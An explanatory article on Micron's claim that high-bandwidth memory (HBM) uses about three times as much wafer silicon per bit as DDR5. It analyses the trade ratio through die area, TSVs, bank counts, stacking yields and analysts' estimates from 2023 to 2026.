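# Micron's 2026 warning that HBM takes ever more silicon than ordinary memory

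## What HBM is and what its silicon penalty measures

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips mounted beside the processors that run AI models. On 23 August 2026, Raghu Sreeramaneni, an HBM design fellow at the American memory maker Micron, told the Hot Chips conference at Stanford that HBM takes roughly three times as much silicon as the same capacity of DDR5, the standard memory of PCs and servers. He said the gap grows with each generation and, when pressed on whether newer parts narrow it, answered that it is "definitely not getting better", according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026). He added that memory keeps falling further behind computation.

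### Cells, dies and wafers

HBM and DDR5 store data in the same way. Both are DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), a computer's working memory, which holds the programs and data in use and loses them when the power goes off. A DRAM cell stores one bit and consists of a tiny capacitor and a transistor. The capacitor's charge represents a 1 or a 0, and the transistor connects the capacitor to a wire when the chip reads or writes the bit. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to restore, or refresh, every cell at regular intervals, which is why the memory is called "dynamic".

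The cells lie in a grid of rows and columns. To read a bit, the chip opens a whole row of one or two kilobytes, connecting its cells to amplifiers that detect very small voltages, and then picks out the part it needs. A bank is a section of the chip that can do this independently. Each bank can have only one row open at a time, but one bank can send data while another opens a row, so a chip with more banks can keep more reads going at once.

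All these amplifiers, drivers and control circuits take up space on the chip. *Scaling DRAM Technology to Meet Future Demands* (Woo, Elsasser and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by engineers from Samsung and the memory-interface company Rambus, puts the cells' share of a DRAM chip's area at about half. The types of DRAM on the market all use the same cell and differ mainly in the surrounding circuits and the packaging. HBM has many more banks than DDR5 and far more wiring to serve them, which is one reason its chips are larger for the same number of bits.

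Factories make memory chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. They print the same pattern many times over the disc, then cut the copies apart into dies. Since most of the work goes into the wafer as a whole, the cost of each working bit depends on how many bits fit on a wafer and on the yield, the share of dies that work. Makers fit more bits on a wafer by moving to a newer process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with smaller memory cells.

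Memory companies measure factory capacity in wafers and output in bits, and the two can move in opposite directions. In its *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024), Micron expected demand for DRAM bits to grow by a mid-teens percentage a year over the medium term, but expected to end that fiscal year with over 10% less DRAM wafer capacity than at its 2022 peak. Denser chips supplied most of the growth in bits for decades, but they now supply less of it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) notes that DRAM dies used to quadruple in capacity every three to six years, while the latest quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014, will take more than ten years. This slower growth in bits per wafer makes it harder to accommodate a product like HBM, which needs more silicon per bit.

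### The stack and the module

The base die, at the bottom of an HBM stack, has no memory cells and relays signals between the processor and the memory dies above it. Through HBM3E, the previous generation, makers produced the base die with the same process as the memory. For HBM4 they switched to a logic process, the kind processor makers use. This leaves room for additional circuits, such as the memory controller that normally sits in the processor, according to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026).

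Between four and sixteen memory dies are stacked on the base die. Vertical wires called through-silicon vias (TSVs) run through them. *Exploring the Efficiency of 3D-Stacked AI Chip Architecture for LLM Inference* (2026) describes TSVs as copper-filled channels surrounded by insulation, with small bumps at the die surfaces to make contact. In HBM2, the TSVs form a stripe down the middle of each die and carry power as well as data, according to *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026). Each memory die serves only some of the stack's data wires, through independent channels, and together the dies keep all the wires in use.

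The stack and the processor sit side by side on an interposer, a sheet of silicon that carries much finer wiring than a circuit board can. Woo and colleagues give the minimum spacing of HBM's contacts as 65 micrometres, about a tenth of the spacing under an ordinary chip package. Only contacts this dense can connect 2,048 data wires to a single stack. The processor, the interposer and several stacks are assembled into one package, so the buyer of an accelerator (a processor for AI work, such as a GPU) can neither replace its HBM nor add more.

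A DDR5 module, by contrast, is a circuit board about 13 centimetres long that holds its DRAM chips in separate packages and plugs into a socket some distance from the processor. A technician can swap a faulty module or fit a larger one, but the socket and the longer path make it harder to keep fast signals clean. The module also has only 64 wires for data.

HBM has many more wires than other memory. Those wires are usually described as slow, which is still fair in comparison with graphics memory but no longer with DDR5. The first HBM had 1,024 wires at 1 gigabit per second each. The latest graphics memory has 32 wires at up to 48 gigabits. Ma and Patterson compare an HBM4 stack with a DDR5 module, both running at 6.4 gigabits per wire. The stack delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second and the module 51, a factor of 32 that comes entirely from the number of wires. The stack draws 40 watts to the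 module's 12, but moves about ten times as much data per watt. The module holds more, with 64 gigabytes to the stack's 48.

The table follows Ma and Patterson and gives the upper limits for each generation. Bandwidth is the amount of data a stack can deliver per second.

| Generation | Year introduced | Data wires per stack | Gigabits per second per wire | Most dies per stack | Most capacity (GB) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) |
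|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM1 | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 4 | 4 | 128 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 8 | 8 | 307 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 12 | 24 | 461 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 12 | 24 | 819 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 16 | 48 | 1,254 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 16 | 64 | 2,048 |

For ten years the designers kept the interface the same width and made each wire faster, then doubled the width with HBM4. Bandwidth and capacity have both grown sixteenfold since 2013, so HBM4 has about as much bandwidth per gigabyte as HBM1 did.

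Actual products both exceed and fall short of these limits. The table's HBM4 row matches the standard that JEDEC, the industry's standards body, published in April 2025, but in *Total Recall*, a report for the investment bank William Blair, Naji and Bilbao (2026) expected HBM4 to run at more than 11 gigabits per wire. The taller of the two HBM3E stacks that Micron announced had twelve dies and 36 gigabytes, well short of the table's 48 gigabytes.

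### Why AI models need it, and who makes it

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor must fetch the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from HBM into its arithmetic units, as *A3C3* (2026) explains. (Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, but they are also larger.) The fetching takes longer than the arithmetic, so the processor waits for data.

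Suppose a model has 200 gigabytes of weights and must read all of them for every token. Eight HBM4 stacks, the number on Nvidia's Rubin processor, can together deliver about 16,400 gigabytes per second at the standard's speed. One pass through the weights then takes about 12 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 80 tokens per second. Eight of the DDR5 modules in Ma and Patterson's comparison would take about half a second per pass, or two tokens per second.

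Operators reduce the problem by answering many users at once, so that one pass through the weights serves all of them. But each conversation also has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that grows with the length of the text and that the processor must read again for every new token. This limit, which engineers call the memory wall, is much weaker while the model reads a question, because it can process all the question's tokens together, and arithmetic is often the bottleneck at that stage. The 2026 review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* concludes that memory matters more than arithmetic over the whole job.

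SK hynix and Samsung, both in South Korea, and Micron supply nearly all HBM. SamMobile (2026), citing the research firm Counterpoint, reported that SK hynix had 50% of the HBM market and Samsung 33% in the second quarter of 2026, which leaves at most 17% for Micron. These shares shift quickly; Samsung had only 21% one quarter earlier. The same three companies also dominate DRAM as a whole. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives Samsung 38%, SK hynix 25% and Micron 24% for the second quarter, with the Chinese maker CXMT fourth at 10%.

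Speakers from all three makers appeared in the Hot Chips (2026) session where Sreeramaneni gave his talk. In *HBM der Zukunft*, a report on that session, Rißka (2026) found the three competing hard over HBM while rather little was happening in ordinary memory. A company deciding how much HBM to make is therefore usually also deciding how much DDR5 to make. Micron earns money on both, so it is not a neutral source on that trade-off.

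### The trade ratio

Micron's "trade ratio" is the number of wafers needed to make a given quantity of HBM bits divided by the number needed to make the same quantity of DDR5 bits. If 100 wafers yield 300 units of DDR5 bits but only 100 units of HBM bits, the ratio is 3. In its 2024 remarks, Micron specified that both products must be made on the same process node. If HBM were made on an older node than DDR5, the ratio would reflect the difference in nodes as well as the effect of HBM's design.

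If a factory processes 1,000 wafers a month, all for DDR5, and gets 3,000 units of bits from them, moving 100 wafers to HBM leaves it making 2,700 units of DDR5 and 100 of HBM. The supply of DDR5 drops by 10% and the supply of all bits by about 7%, although the factory processes as many wafers as before. If a new generation of HBM then raises the ratio from 3 to 4, the factory needs 133 wafers to make the same 100 units of HBM, and it gives up 400 units of DDR5 instead of 300. The trend in the ratio therefore matters as well as its level, because a rising ratio reduces the supply of DDR5 even if orders for HBM don't grow.

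The ratio counts only working bits, so it reflects the dies lost in production as well as the size of each die. A ratio of 3 therefore does not mean that an HBM die is three times as large as a DDR5 die of the same capacity, though reports of "three times the wafer area" can give that impression. To use invented numbers, if the HBM die were twice as large and only two thirds as many dies ended up in a working product, the ratio would be 2 times 1.5, or 3. ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Micron's slides attribute the threefold figure to design, packaging and manufacturing complexity combined. A maker could therefore lower its ratio by improving yields, without changing the design. Micron's 2024 definition doesn't say whether the base die counts, but in a stack with twelve memory dies it is one die in thirteen, so it cannot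 change the figure by much.

The ratio does not include the expense of making the TSVs, stacking the dies and mounting them on an interposer. Naji and Bilbao list higher TSV and packaging costs among HBM's drawbacks, along with lower yields, and they have little reason to exaggerate drawbacks, since William Blair does business with companies it covers. The ratio also does not reflect shortages of packaging capacity. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* finds that a lack of stacking and interposer capacity has repeatedly held back accelerator production, so a maker with spare wafers may still be unable to turn them into finished HBM. The ratio also omits the time needed for stacking and the associated tests, which take place after the wafer is finished.

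The ratio also doesn't account for HBM's higher bandwidth. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, the HBM4 stack offers 34 gigabytes per second for each gigabyte it holds, about 43 times as much as the DDR5 module's 0.8. Even if each bit of HBM takes three times the silicon, a wafer of HBM supplies about 14 times the bandwidth of a wafer of DDR5. That figure depends on the module, and would be about 7 with 32-gigabyte modules of the same speed. So although HBM needs more silicon than DDR5 for the same capacity, it needs less for the same bandwidth.

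## December 2023 to March 2024: Micron first puts a number on the penalty

Micron published a figure for the size of an HBM die before it published one for the wafers HBM uses. On 27 September 2023 its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors that across the industry an HBM3E die was roughly twice the size of a DDR5 die of the same capacity. HBM also needs a base die and a complicated package that lowers yields, he said in Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023), so it would absorb "an outsized portion of industry wafer supply". He did not say how large a portion. Three months earlier, Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) described very strong demand for HBM but gave no figure for the silicon it takes.

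Micron first gave a wafer figure on 20 December 2023. In Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023), Mehrotra again cited the die size, the base die and the packaging losses, and said that together they made HBM consume "more than two times the wafer supply as D5" (DDR5) for a given number of bits. On 20 March 2024 he raised the figure to approximately three times and specified that the comparison was "in the same technology node". Micron also predicted that HBM4 would have a higher trade ratio than HBM3E because of its higher performance and more complex packaging. Mehrotra repeated the figure and the prediction in June, in Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024). By February 2026, TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) put the ratio at roughly three to four.

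The March figure of three is consistent with the December figure of more than two, but anyone who had taken the earlier figure to mean 2.1 or 2.2 would have had to raise their estimate considerably. Mehrotra did not explain the change in his prepared remarks. Micron had started volume production of HBM3E in the meantime and presumably knew more about yields, but he presented both figures as applying to the whole industry.

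### From twice the die to three times the wafers

The causes that Mehrotra listed multiply:

trade ratio = die-area ratio × (1 + base-die share) ÷ relative yield

The die-area ratio is the area of an HBM memory die divided by the area of a DDR5 die of the same capacity. The base-die share is the area of the base die divided by the total area of the memory dies above it. Relative yield is the share of HBM silicon that ends up in working stacks divided by the share of DDR5 silicon that ends up in working chips.

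The 24-gigabyte HBM3E that Micron was mass-producing in early 2024 had eight memory dies. If the base die, which for HBM3E also came from DRAM wafers, is as large as a memory die, it adds an eighth to the silicon. Multiplying by Micron's die-size ratio of 2 gives 2 × 1.125 = 2.25 before any yield loss. HBM would therefore need more than twice as many wafers as DDR5 even if their yields were equal, so readers could infer almost nothing about yield from the December figure.

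Dividing 2.25 by a relative yield of 0.75 gives 3. Micron did not publish a relative yield, so 0.75 is an assumption chosen to match the March figure. At that level, if 90% of DDR5 silicon works, 67.5% of HBM silicon does. The ratio depends heavily on this assumption. A relative yield of 0.9 gives 2.5, and 0.6 gives 3.75.

Some loss is hard to avoid, because one bad joint can ruin a stack of otherwise good dies. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, give a simplified calculation in which each bonding step succeeds 99% of the time, so 92% of eight-layer stacks work. For that figure to fall to 75%, the HBM dies would also have to yield about a fifth worse than DDR5 dies. That fits the article's view that HBM loses more in making the wafers than in stacking the dies, partly because the TSVs have to deliver enough power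 to every layer.

Taller stacks need not change the ratio much. Compared with a stack of eight memory dies, a stack of twelve spreads the base die over more memory, which cuts the base-die factor from 1.125 to 1.083, but it needs four more bonding steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the two effects almost cancel and the ratio stays at 3.

### Why the node has to be the same

The ratio can change considerably when HBM and DDR5 are made on different nodes. Suppose the ratio is 3 when they share a node, and the newer of two nodes fits 30% more bits on a wafer. The ratio is then 3.9 if HBM is on the older node and DDR5 is on the newer one, and 2.3 if HBM is on the newer node and DDR5 is on the older one.

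In 2024, SK hynix and Micron made HBM3E on the 1-beta node and Samsung made it on the older 1-alpha, according to *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (2024), a release from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. Comparing Samsung's HBM3E with DDR5 made on 1-beta would therefore have overstated the ratio.

The condition also suits the choice manufacturers faced. TrendForce expected HBM to take 35% of the wafers they started on their newest nodes by the end of 2024, leaving the rest for DDR5 and for LPDDR5X, the memory in phones. HBM was mostly displacing other new products, so a comparison with DDR5 from an older line would have understated what manufacturers gave up. Tsai and Ke's *With HBM pie too tempting, could Micron sacrifice production capacity* kept the condition, which is easy to drop, when it reported Micron's figure a few days later.

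### What analysts outside Micron estimated

Two days before Micron's March statement, TrendForce published estimates that imply a lower ratio. Wu (2024), in *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*, estimated that an HBM die is 35–45% larger than a DDR5 die of the same process and capacity, and that HBM's yield, including the TSVs and packaging, is 20–30% lower. With one base die for every eight memory dies, those figures give a ratio of 1.9 to 2.3. Wu also found that HBM takes one and a half to two months longer to make than DDR5, so a factory that switches wafers to HBM loses DDR5 output well before it has any HBM to sell.

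By 20 May TrendForce was giving higher figures, with HBM needing 60% more wafer area and yielding only 50–60%. The yields are absolute, so they have to be divided by DDR5's yield. If that was 90%, the ratio is between 2.7 and 3.2, in line with Micron's.

SemiAnalysis agreed with Micron about the die. Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024) wrote in *The Memory Wall* that the space for TSVs makes an HBM die twice the size of a standard one. In the firm's 2025 article, Patel and colleagues gave a more precise comparison of two SK hynix products on the same node. The company's DDR4, the predecessor of DDR5, held 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre and its HBM3 held 0.16, so HBM3 needed 1.85 times as much die area per bit. The ratio to DDR5 would probably be somewhat lower, since Micron's managers told analysts in December 2023 that DDR5 dies are inherently larger than DDR4 dies.

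| Source of the figures | Die-area ratio | Relative yield | Resulting trade ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, December 2023 | 2 | 0.75 (assumed) | 3.0 |
| Wu, March 2024 | 1.35–1.45 | 0.70–0.80 | 1.9–2.3 |
| TrendForce, May 2024 | 1.6 | 0.56–0.67 (DDR5 yield of 90% assumed) | 2.7–3.2 |
| Patel and colleagues, SK hynix dies | 1.85 | 0.75 (assumed) | 2.8 |

All four rows include one base die for every eight memory dies.

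Differences between nodes cannot explain Wu's low result, because she compared dies on the same process, as Micron did. Her result may be lower partly because she described HBM in general, when HBM3 was the mainstream product, while Micron's figure and TrendForce's later one concern HBM3E in its first months of production, when yields are usually at their worst. That would not resolve the disagreement about die size, 40% larger against 100% larger, and neither Micron nor TrendForce explained how it got its number. The SK hynix densities come from a single pair of products, but they are much closer to Micron's figure than to Wu's.

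TrendForce's data also allow a check that doesn't need die sizes or yields. Wu expected HBM to occupy 14% of the industry's DRAM capacity by the end of 2024, and TrendForce's *HBM Prices to Increase by 5–10% in 2025* (2024) put HBM at 5% of the bits for that year. If 14% of the wafers produce 5% of the bits and the other 86% produce 95%, HBM takes about 3.1 times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM. This estimate is rough. HBM capacity was growing fast, so using its year-end share makes the ratio too high for the year as a whole. But much of the remaining capacity was on old nodes with fewer bits per wafer, which makes the ratio lower than it would be against new DDR5. Three still seems a fair figure for HBM3E in 2024, give or take perhaps 0.5.

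### Whether every maker had the same ratio

On the March call, C.J. Muse, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, asked how the three big makers' shift of wafers to HBM was affecting DDR5 supply. Mehrotra replied that the factor of three "is really common across the industry" and that it was putting "tremendous pressure" on the supply of other memory, according to Insider Monkey's transcript.

The ratio almost certainly differed between companies, because their yields differed so much. TrendForce, citing the newspaper Business Korea, reported that SK hynix's HBM3E yield was better than the 60–70% the industry had guessed. Patel and colleagues, by contrast, called Samsung's HBM yields "shockingly poor" and blamed design mistakes as well as the older node. As an illustration with invented numbers, if both companies had dies of double size, relative yields of 0.85 and 0.5 would mean ratios of 2.6 and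 4.5. Micron was also not in the best position to speak for the industry. According to AllMind's *Q1 2024 Micron Technology Inc Post Earnings Analyst Call*, its managers admitted in December that they were starting from a trailing position in HBM, with only some earlier production of HBM2E to learn from.

### What Micron wanted investors to conclude

Micron was recovering from a deep slump when it gave these figures. In fiscal 2023 its revenue had fallen 49% to $15.5 billion, and it had lost $4.8 billion from operations. In the quarter it reported that December, its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was near 1%, and it lost another $955 million from operations. By March the margin had reached 20% and Micron had an operating profit of $204 million. That profit depended on a $382 million benefit from selling inventory it had already written down.

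Tight supply was good news for Micron, and Mehrotra presented HBM's need for silicon as a reason to expect prices to hold. In September he listed HBM's doubled die size among the developments that would help rebalance the market, as Insider Monkey's *Micron Technology, Inc. (NASDAQ:MU) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* shows. In December Mehdi Hosseini of Susquehanna Financial asked him why HBM would be any different from earlier high-margin products, which memory makers had always crowded into until the margins eroded. Mehrotra talked mostly about the growth of AI, but he also said that HBM needs more than twice the wafers and so strengthens "the supply-demand balance of the industry", according to AllMind's *MU Q1 2024 Earnings Call*.

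So Micron had a motive to stress a high ratio, but also one to play it down, because big dies are expensive and, as its managers conceded on the AllMind transcript, the doubled die would slow the industry's cost reductions. The outside estimates suggest that Micron did not exaggerate much, if at all.

HBM was not yet the main reason for tight supply, however. TrendForce put it at 2% of DRAM bits in 2023, or about 6% of wafers if HBM takes three times as many wafers per bit. Micron was starting nearly 30% fewer wafers than at the 2022 peak. It was also moving idle machines from old nodes to new ones, where each wafer needs more steps, and this permanently lowered its capacity. Mehrotra was mainly arguing about what would happen as HBM grew, and he expected demand for it to rise by more than 50% a year.

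Makers accepted the penalty because HBM sold for much more. In May 2024, TrendForce estimated that it cost about five times as much as DDR5. Since HBM took three times as many wafers for the same number of bits, each wafer of it brought in about 1.7 times as much revenue as a wafer of DDR5, before the cost of stacking and packaging. That advantage would disappear if DDR5 prices rose by two thirds and HBM prices stayed the same.

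## 2024 to 2026: why HBM4 takes more silicon than HBM3E

In December 2025 Mehrotra extended Micron's forecast about HBM4 to later generations, telling investors that the trade ratio was three to one and "only increases with future generations of HBM" (Micron, *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2025). In May 2026 Manish Bhatia, who runs Micron's operations, said HBM needed more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM (all DRAM other than HBM), according to *Micron*, Otto's 2026 preview for S&P Global of the company's results. Neither man gave a separate figure for HBM4. Micron had expected a higher ratio because of performance, which mostly affects the size of the die, and packaging, which mostly affects the yield.

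### What surrounds the cells

HBM and DDR5 use the same cells, so their dies differ in size because of the circuits around the cells. When a typical bank opens a row, only 256 of its roughly 8,000 amplifiers can pass their data on at a time, according to the 2024 article by Patel and colleagues. A die therefore reads far more data than it sends, and designers who want more bandwidth have to add wiring, banks or both.

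A DDR5 die has 32 banks and an HBM4 die has 256, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). ServeTheHome gives 128 for HBM3E. The HBM counts depend on how many channels each die has. Each channel has two halves, each with four groups of four banks, as *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* shows for HBM2, so one channel has 32 banks, as many as a whole DDR5 die. Four dies together supply all the channels of a stack. HBM3E has 16 channels, or four per die, which gives 4 × 32 = 128 banks per die. HBM4 has 32 channels, or eight per die, which gives 8 × 32 = 256.

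Dividing the same cells among more banks adds no storage, but each bank needs its own circuits to select a row, drive it and time the reading. LPDDR6, the new memory for phones, requires similar duplication. Each die is split into two halves that can work separately, so it needs two sets of command and control circuits. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026), a review of that year's International Solid-State Circuits Conference, estimates from photographs of the dies that the second set takes up about 5% of the area. An HBM4 die, by comparison, has eight channels that work separately. Control circuits are also bulky on a memory die because makers tune the process for storing charge. Logic made in a DRAM process is about a tenth as dense as logic made in a logic process, according to *PAM* (2026), a design for memory with built-in processors.

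The data then has to leave the die. An HBM3E die has 256 data pins, a quarter of the stack's 1,024 wires, and a common type of DDR5 die has 8. At 8 gigabits per second per pin, a speed both can reach, their bandwidths are:

HBM3E: 256 pins × 8 Gb/s = 2,048 Gb/s = 256 GB/s

DDR5: 8 pins × 8 Gb/s = 64 Gb/s = 8 GB/s

The HBM3E die delivers 32 times as much data per second as the DDR5 die, with only four times as many banks. Each of its banks supplies 2 gigabytes per second on average, compared with 0.25 on the DDR5 die, and the paths from the banks to the pins have to be wide enough to carry that data. Even so, Patel and colleagues estimate that the banks could supply 16 times as much data as an HBM die's data lines can carry. In a stack of eight or twelve dies, groups of four take turns on the same wires, so a taller stack has more capacity but no more bandwidth.

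High bandwidth takes extra die area even in unstacked memory. GDDR7, the latest graphics memory, has no TSVs, yet it usually stores only about 70% as many bits per square millimetre as LPDDR5X, which makes a die of the same capacity about 1.4 times as large. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this to the larger circuits that high speed requires around the cells. TSVs are therefore unlikely to account for all of the extra area HBM needs.

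Through-silicon vias (TSVs) account for a good part of the extra silicon, because memory cells can't occupy the same space. Most TSVs carry something other than data, because the stack needs many of them to deliver power. Current for the top die has to pass through every die below it, and refreshing the cells draws a lot of power. For HBM3E, SK hynix spread the power TSVs around the die instead of placing them in two strips. This raised the number of TSVs almost sixfold and cut the voltage drop on one supply line by up to 75%, according to the 2025 article by Patel and colleagues. Leaving out power TSVs would save area but risk more failures high in the stack.

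SK hynix's HBM4 has more than 20,000 TSVs, about ten for every data wire, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Patel and colleagues say TSVs are usually spaced about 40 micrometres apart. If each die has 20,000 TSVs at that spacing, they occupy 20,000 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 32 square millimetres, nearly a quarter of the stack's footprint of about 140 square millimetres. The area lost is probably smaller, because the spacing in HBM4 may be tighter and other circuits can use some of the gaps.

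### Twice the wires and twice the banks

An HBM4 die has 512 data pins and, at the JEDEC standard's 8 gigabits per second per pin, delivers 512 gigabytes per second. That is still 2 gigabytes per second for each of its 256 banks, so the designers doubled the bandwidth by doubling HBM3E's channels, banks and data paths, on a die that usually holds the same 24 gigabits. Unless the circuits around the memory cells shrink by half, they take up more area per bit. TrendForce also attributes HBM4's larger dies to the greater number of connections. It expected HBM4's price premium to pass 30%, compared with about 20% for HBM3E at its launch.

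Customers also want the pins to run faster than the standard requires. Samsung advertises up to 13 gigabits per second, or 3.3 terabytes per second for a stack. Its HBM4 reaches 11 gigabits with a core voltage below 1 volt and needs more voltage for 13, Ahmad and colleagues found. (They give the standard's own limit as 6.4 gigabits, but 2,048 wires at that speed would deliver only 1.6 terabytes per second, not the 2 terabytes that they and JEDEC both cite.)

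At such speeds, small differences between dies matter because they make signals from different layers arrive at slightly different times. Samsung's stack measures the delay in each channel after it powers up and compensates for it, which alone raised the speed from 7.8 to 9.4 gigabits per second per pin. The compensation circuits take up some space, but the higher speed probably uses more silicon by lowering yield, since a maker has to reject dies that would be good enough for a slower product.

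Error correction helps explain why HBM takes more silicon than DDR5, but it explains little of the increase from HBM3E to HBM4, because HBM has had two layers of error correction since HBM3. According to ServeTheHome's report on Micron's talk, each 256-bit access includes 16 extra bits that the system can use for checking, and a separate code on the die repairs groups of faulty bits. If the die stores those 16 bits on top of its stated capacity, it needs 6.25% more cells. Server DDR5 modules also store checking bits, but on additional chips, so comparing single dies slightly overstates how much more silicon HBM needs.

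### How losses add up in a stack

Taller stacks hardly change the size of a die, but the losses compound with each added layer:

| Success per layer | 8-high stacks that work | 12-high stacks that work | 16-high stacks that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |

Patel and colleagues give a yield of 87% for a 12-layer stack at 99% success per layer, but 0.99 to the twelfth power is 0.886. If success per layer stays at 99%, going from 12 to 16 layers raises the wafers needed per working bit by only 4%. If it drops to 98%, the increase is 22%, because the maker discards more stacks and each discarded stack contains more good dies.

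Such a drop is plausible, because taller stacks need thinner dies. An HBM stack has to be level with the processor beside it, and JEDEC has set the height limit for HBM4 at 775 micrometres, the thickness of a standard wafer. A 12-high stack with its base die therefore has about 60 micrometres per layer, including the gaps, and a 16-high stack has about 46. Thinner dies warp and break more easily. Patel and colleagues point out that slight tilts that do no harm in a few layers can add up to a fault higher in the stack, so the success rate of each layer tends to fall with height. Makers are working on hybrid bonding, which joins dies without solder bumps, partly to leave more room for each die.

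This problem had barely affected HBM4 by August 2026. According to ServeTheHome, SK hynix had 12-high stacks in production and was still qualifying 16-high ones. HBM3E also came in 12-high stacks, but its height limit of 720 micrometres left only about 55 micrometres per layer, so 12-high HBM4 has slightly more room. If HBM4 had a higher trade ratio than 12-high HBM3E in 2026, the number of layers was not the reason.

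Larger dies also have a lower yield simply because of their size. In the simplest model, defects fall at random on the wafer and any defect ruins a die. If 90% of DDR5 dies work, then 81% of dies twice as large would work, and 78% of dies another 15% larger than that. Each working die therefore takes more silicon, both because fewer dies fit on a wafer and because a larger share of them fail. Makers reduce this effect by building in spare rows and columns to replace faulty ones.

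HBM makers also have to test more strictly, because the buyer cannot replace a faulty die. Sreeramaneni said at Hot Chips that one bad DRAM die causes a reliability problem for the whole package (Fireside Alpha, 2026, *Hot Chips '26*). A package with eight 12-high stacks has 96 memory dies, so if one die in a thousand failed in use, about 9% of packages would contain a failed die. SK hynix therefore tests each finished stack before anyone mounts it beside a processor. This protects the interposer and the processor, but the good dies in a failed stack are still lost.

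Actual yields do not simply get worse with each generation. Otto reports that Bhatia said in May that Micron's HBM4 yields were improving faster than expected and that the company was increasing production about twice as fast as it had with 12-high HBM3E. But in June, Praveen Vaidyanathan, who heads Micron's cloud memory products, said that each generation is more complex to manufacture and takes longer to produce, in an interview published by Cutress (2026) as *Q&A with Micron's VP and GM of Memory*.

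Samsung had more trouble, with Ahmad and colleagues estimating that only about half of the dies from its new 1c node worked in 2025, though the figure was improving. A poor yield on a new node raises the cost of HBM4 but doesn't necessarily raise the trade ratio, because DDR5 made on the same node also has a poor yield. The only yield losses that raise the ratio are the additional ones from HBM's larger die and from stacking.

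### What the published sizes show

Figures for comparing dies on the same node are scarce. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, a summary of a teardown, identifies the memory dies in Micron's 12-high HBM3E as 24-gigabit parts on the 1-beta node but does not give their area. Micron's *HBM3E product brief* gives the finished stack's footprint as 11 by 11 millimetres, so each memory die can be at most 121 square millimetres. *PAM* gives the same figure for the area of a typical HBM3 die.

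TechInsights' *Industry-leading DDR5 Technology* gives exact areas only for the first DDR5 dies, which were made on nodes at least two generations older than 1-beta. Samsung presented a 32-gigabit DDR5 die on its 1b node at the 2024 circuits conference. According to All About Circuits' *ISSCC 2024* (2024), the die had to fit a package of at most 10 by 11 millimetres, so the article again gives only an upper limit on die area. The table adds densities from the two articles by Patel and colleagues and from Ahmad and colleagues. Micron's 1-alpha, 1-beta and 1-gamma correspond roughly to the Korean makers' 1a, 1b and 1c, and 1y and 1z came before them.

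| Die | Node | Capacity (Gb) | Area (mm²) | Density (Gb/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix DDR5, first generation | 1y | 16 | 75.2 | 0.21 |
| Samsung DDR5, first generation | 1y | 16 | 73.6 | 0.22 |
| Micron DDR5, first generation | 1z | 16 | 66.3 | 0.24 |
| Samsung DDR5, 2024 | 1b | 32 | at most 110 | at least 0.29 |
| Micron DRAM, type not stated | 1-beta | – | – | 0.435 |
| Samsung LPDDR5X | 1b | – | – | 0.447 |
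| SK hynix HBM3 | 1z | – | – | 0.16 |
| Micron HBM3E | 1-beta | 24 | at most 121 | at least 0.20 |
| SK hynix HBM4 | 1b | 24 | at most 136–141 | at least 0.17 |

The only same-node comparison for HBM3 is still with SK hynix's DDR4, which gives an area ratio of 1.85. Micron's 1-beta DRAM holds 0.435 gigabits per square millimetre and its HBM3E holds at least 0.198, so the ratio for HBM3E is at most 2.2. It should be slightly lower, since memory dies are usually a little smaller than the finished stack. If 0.435 is close to the density of DDR5, this agrees well with Mehrotra's statement that the HBM3E die is roughly twice the size.

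The data are insufficient to calculate a proper area ratio for HBM4. Dividing the same 0.435 by the minimum density of SK hynix's HBM4 gives about 2.5, but this is an upper limit and compares one company's HBM with another company's DRAM.

HBM4's larger footprint is more informative. SK hynix's slides list it as 12.4 by 11 millimetres in one place and 12.8 by 11 in another, which is 13–16% more area than Micron's HBM3E. The two companies' memory dies have the same capacity and are made on nodes of the same generation. If the dies grew as much as the footprint and yields stayed the same, a trade ratio of 3 for HBM3E would become 3.4 or 3.5 for HBM4.

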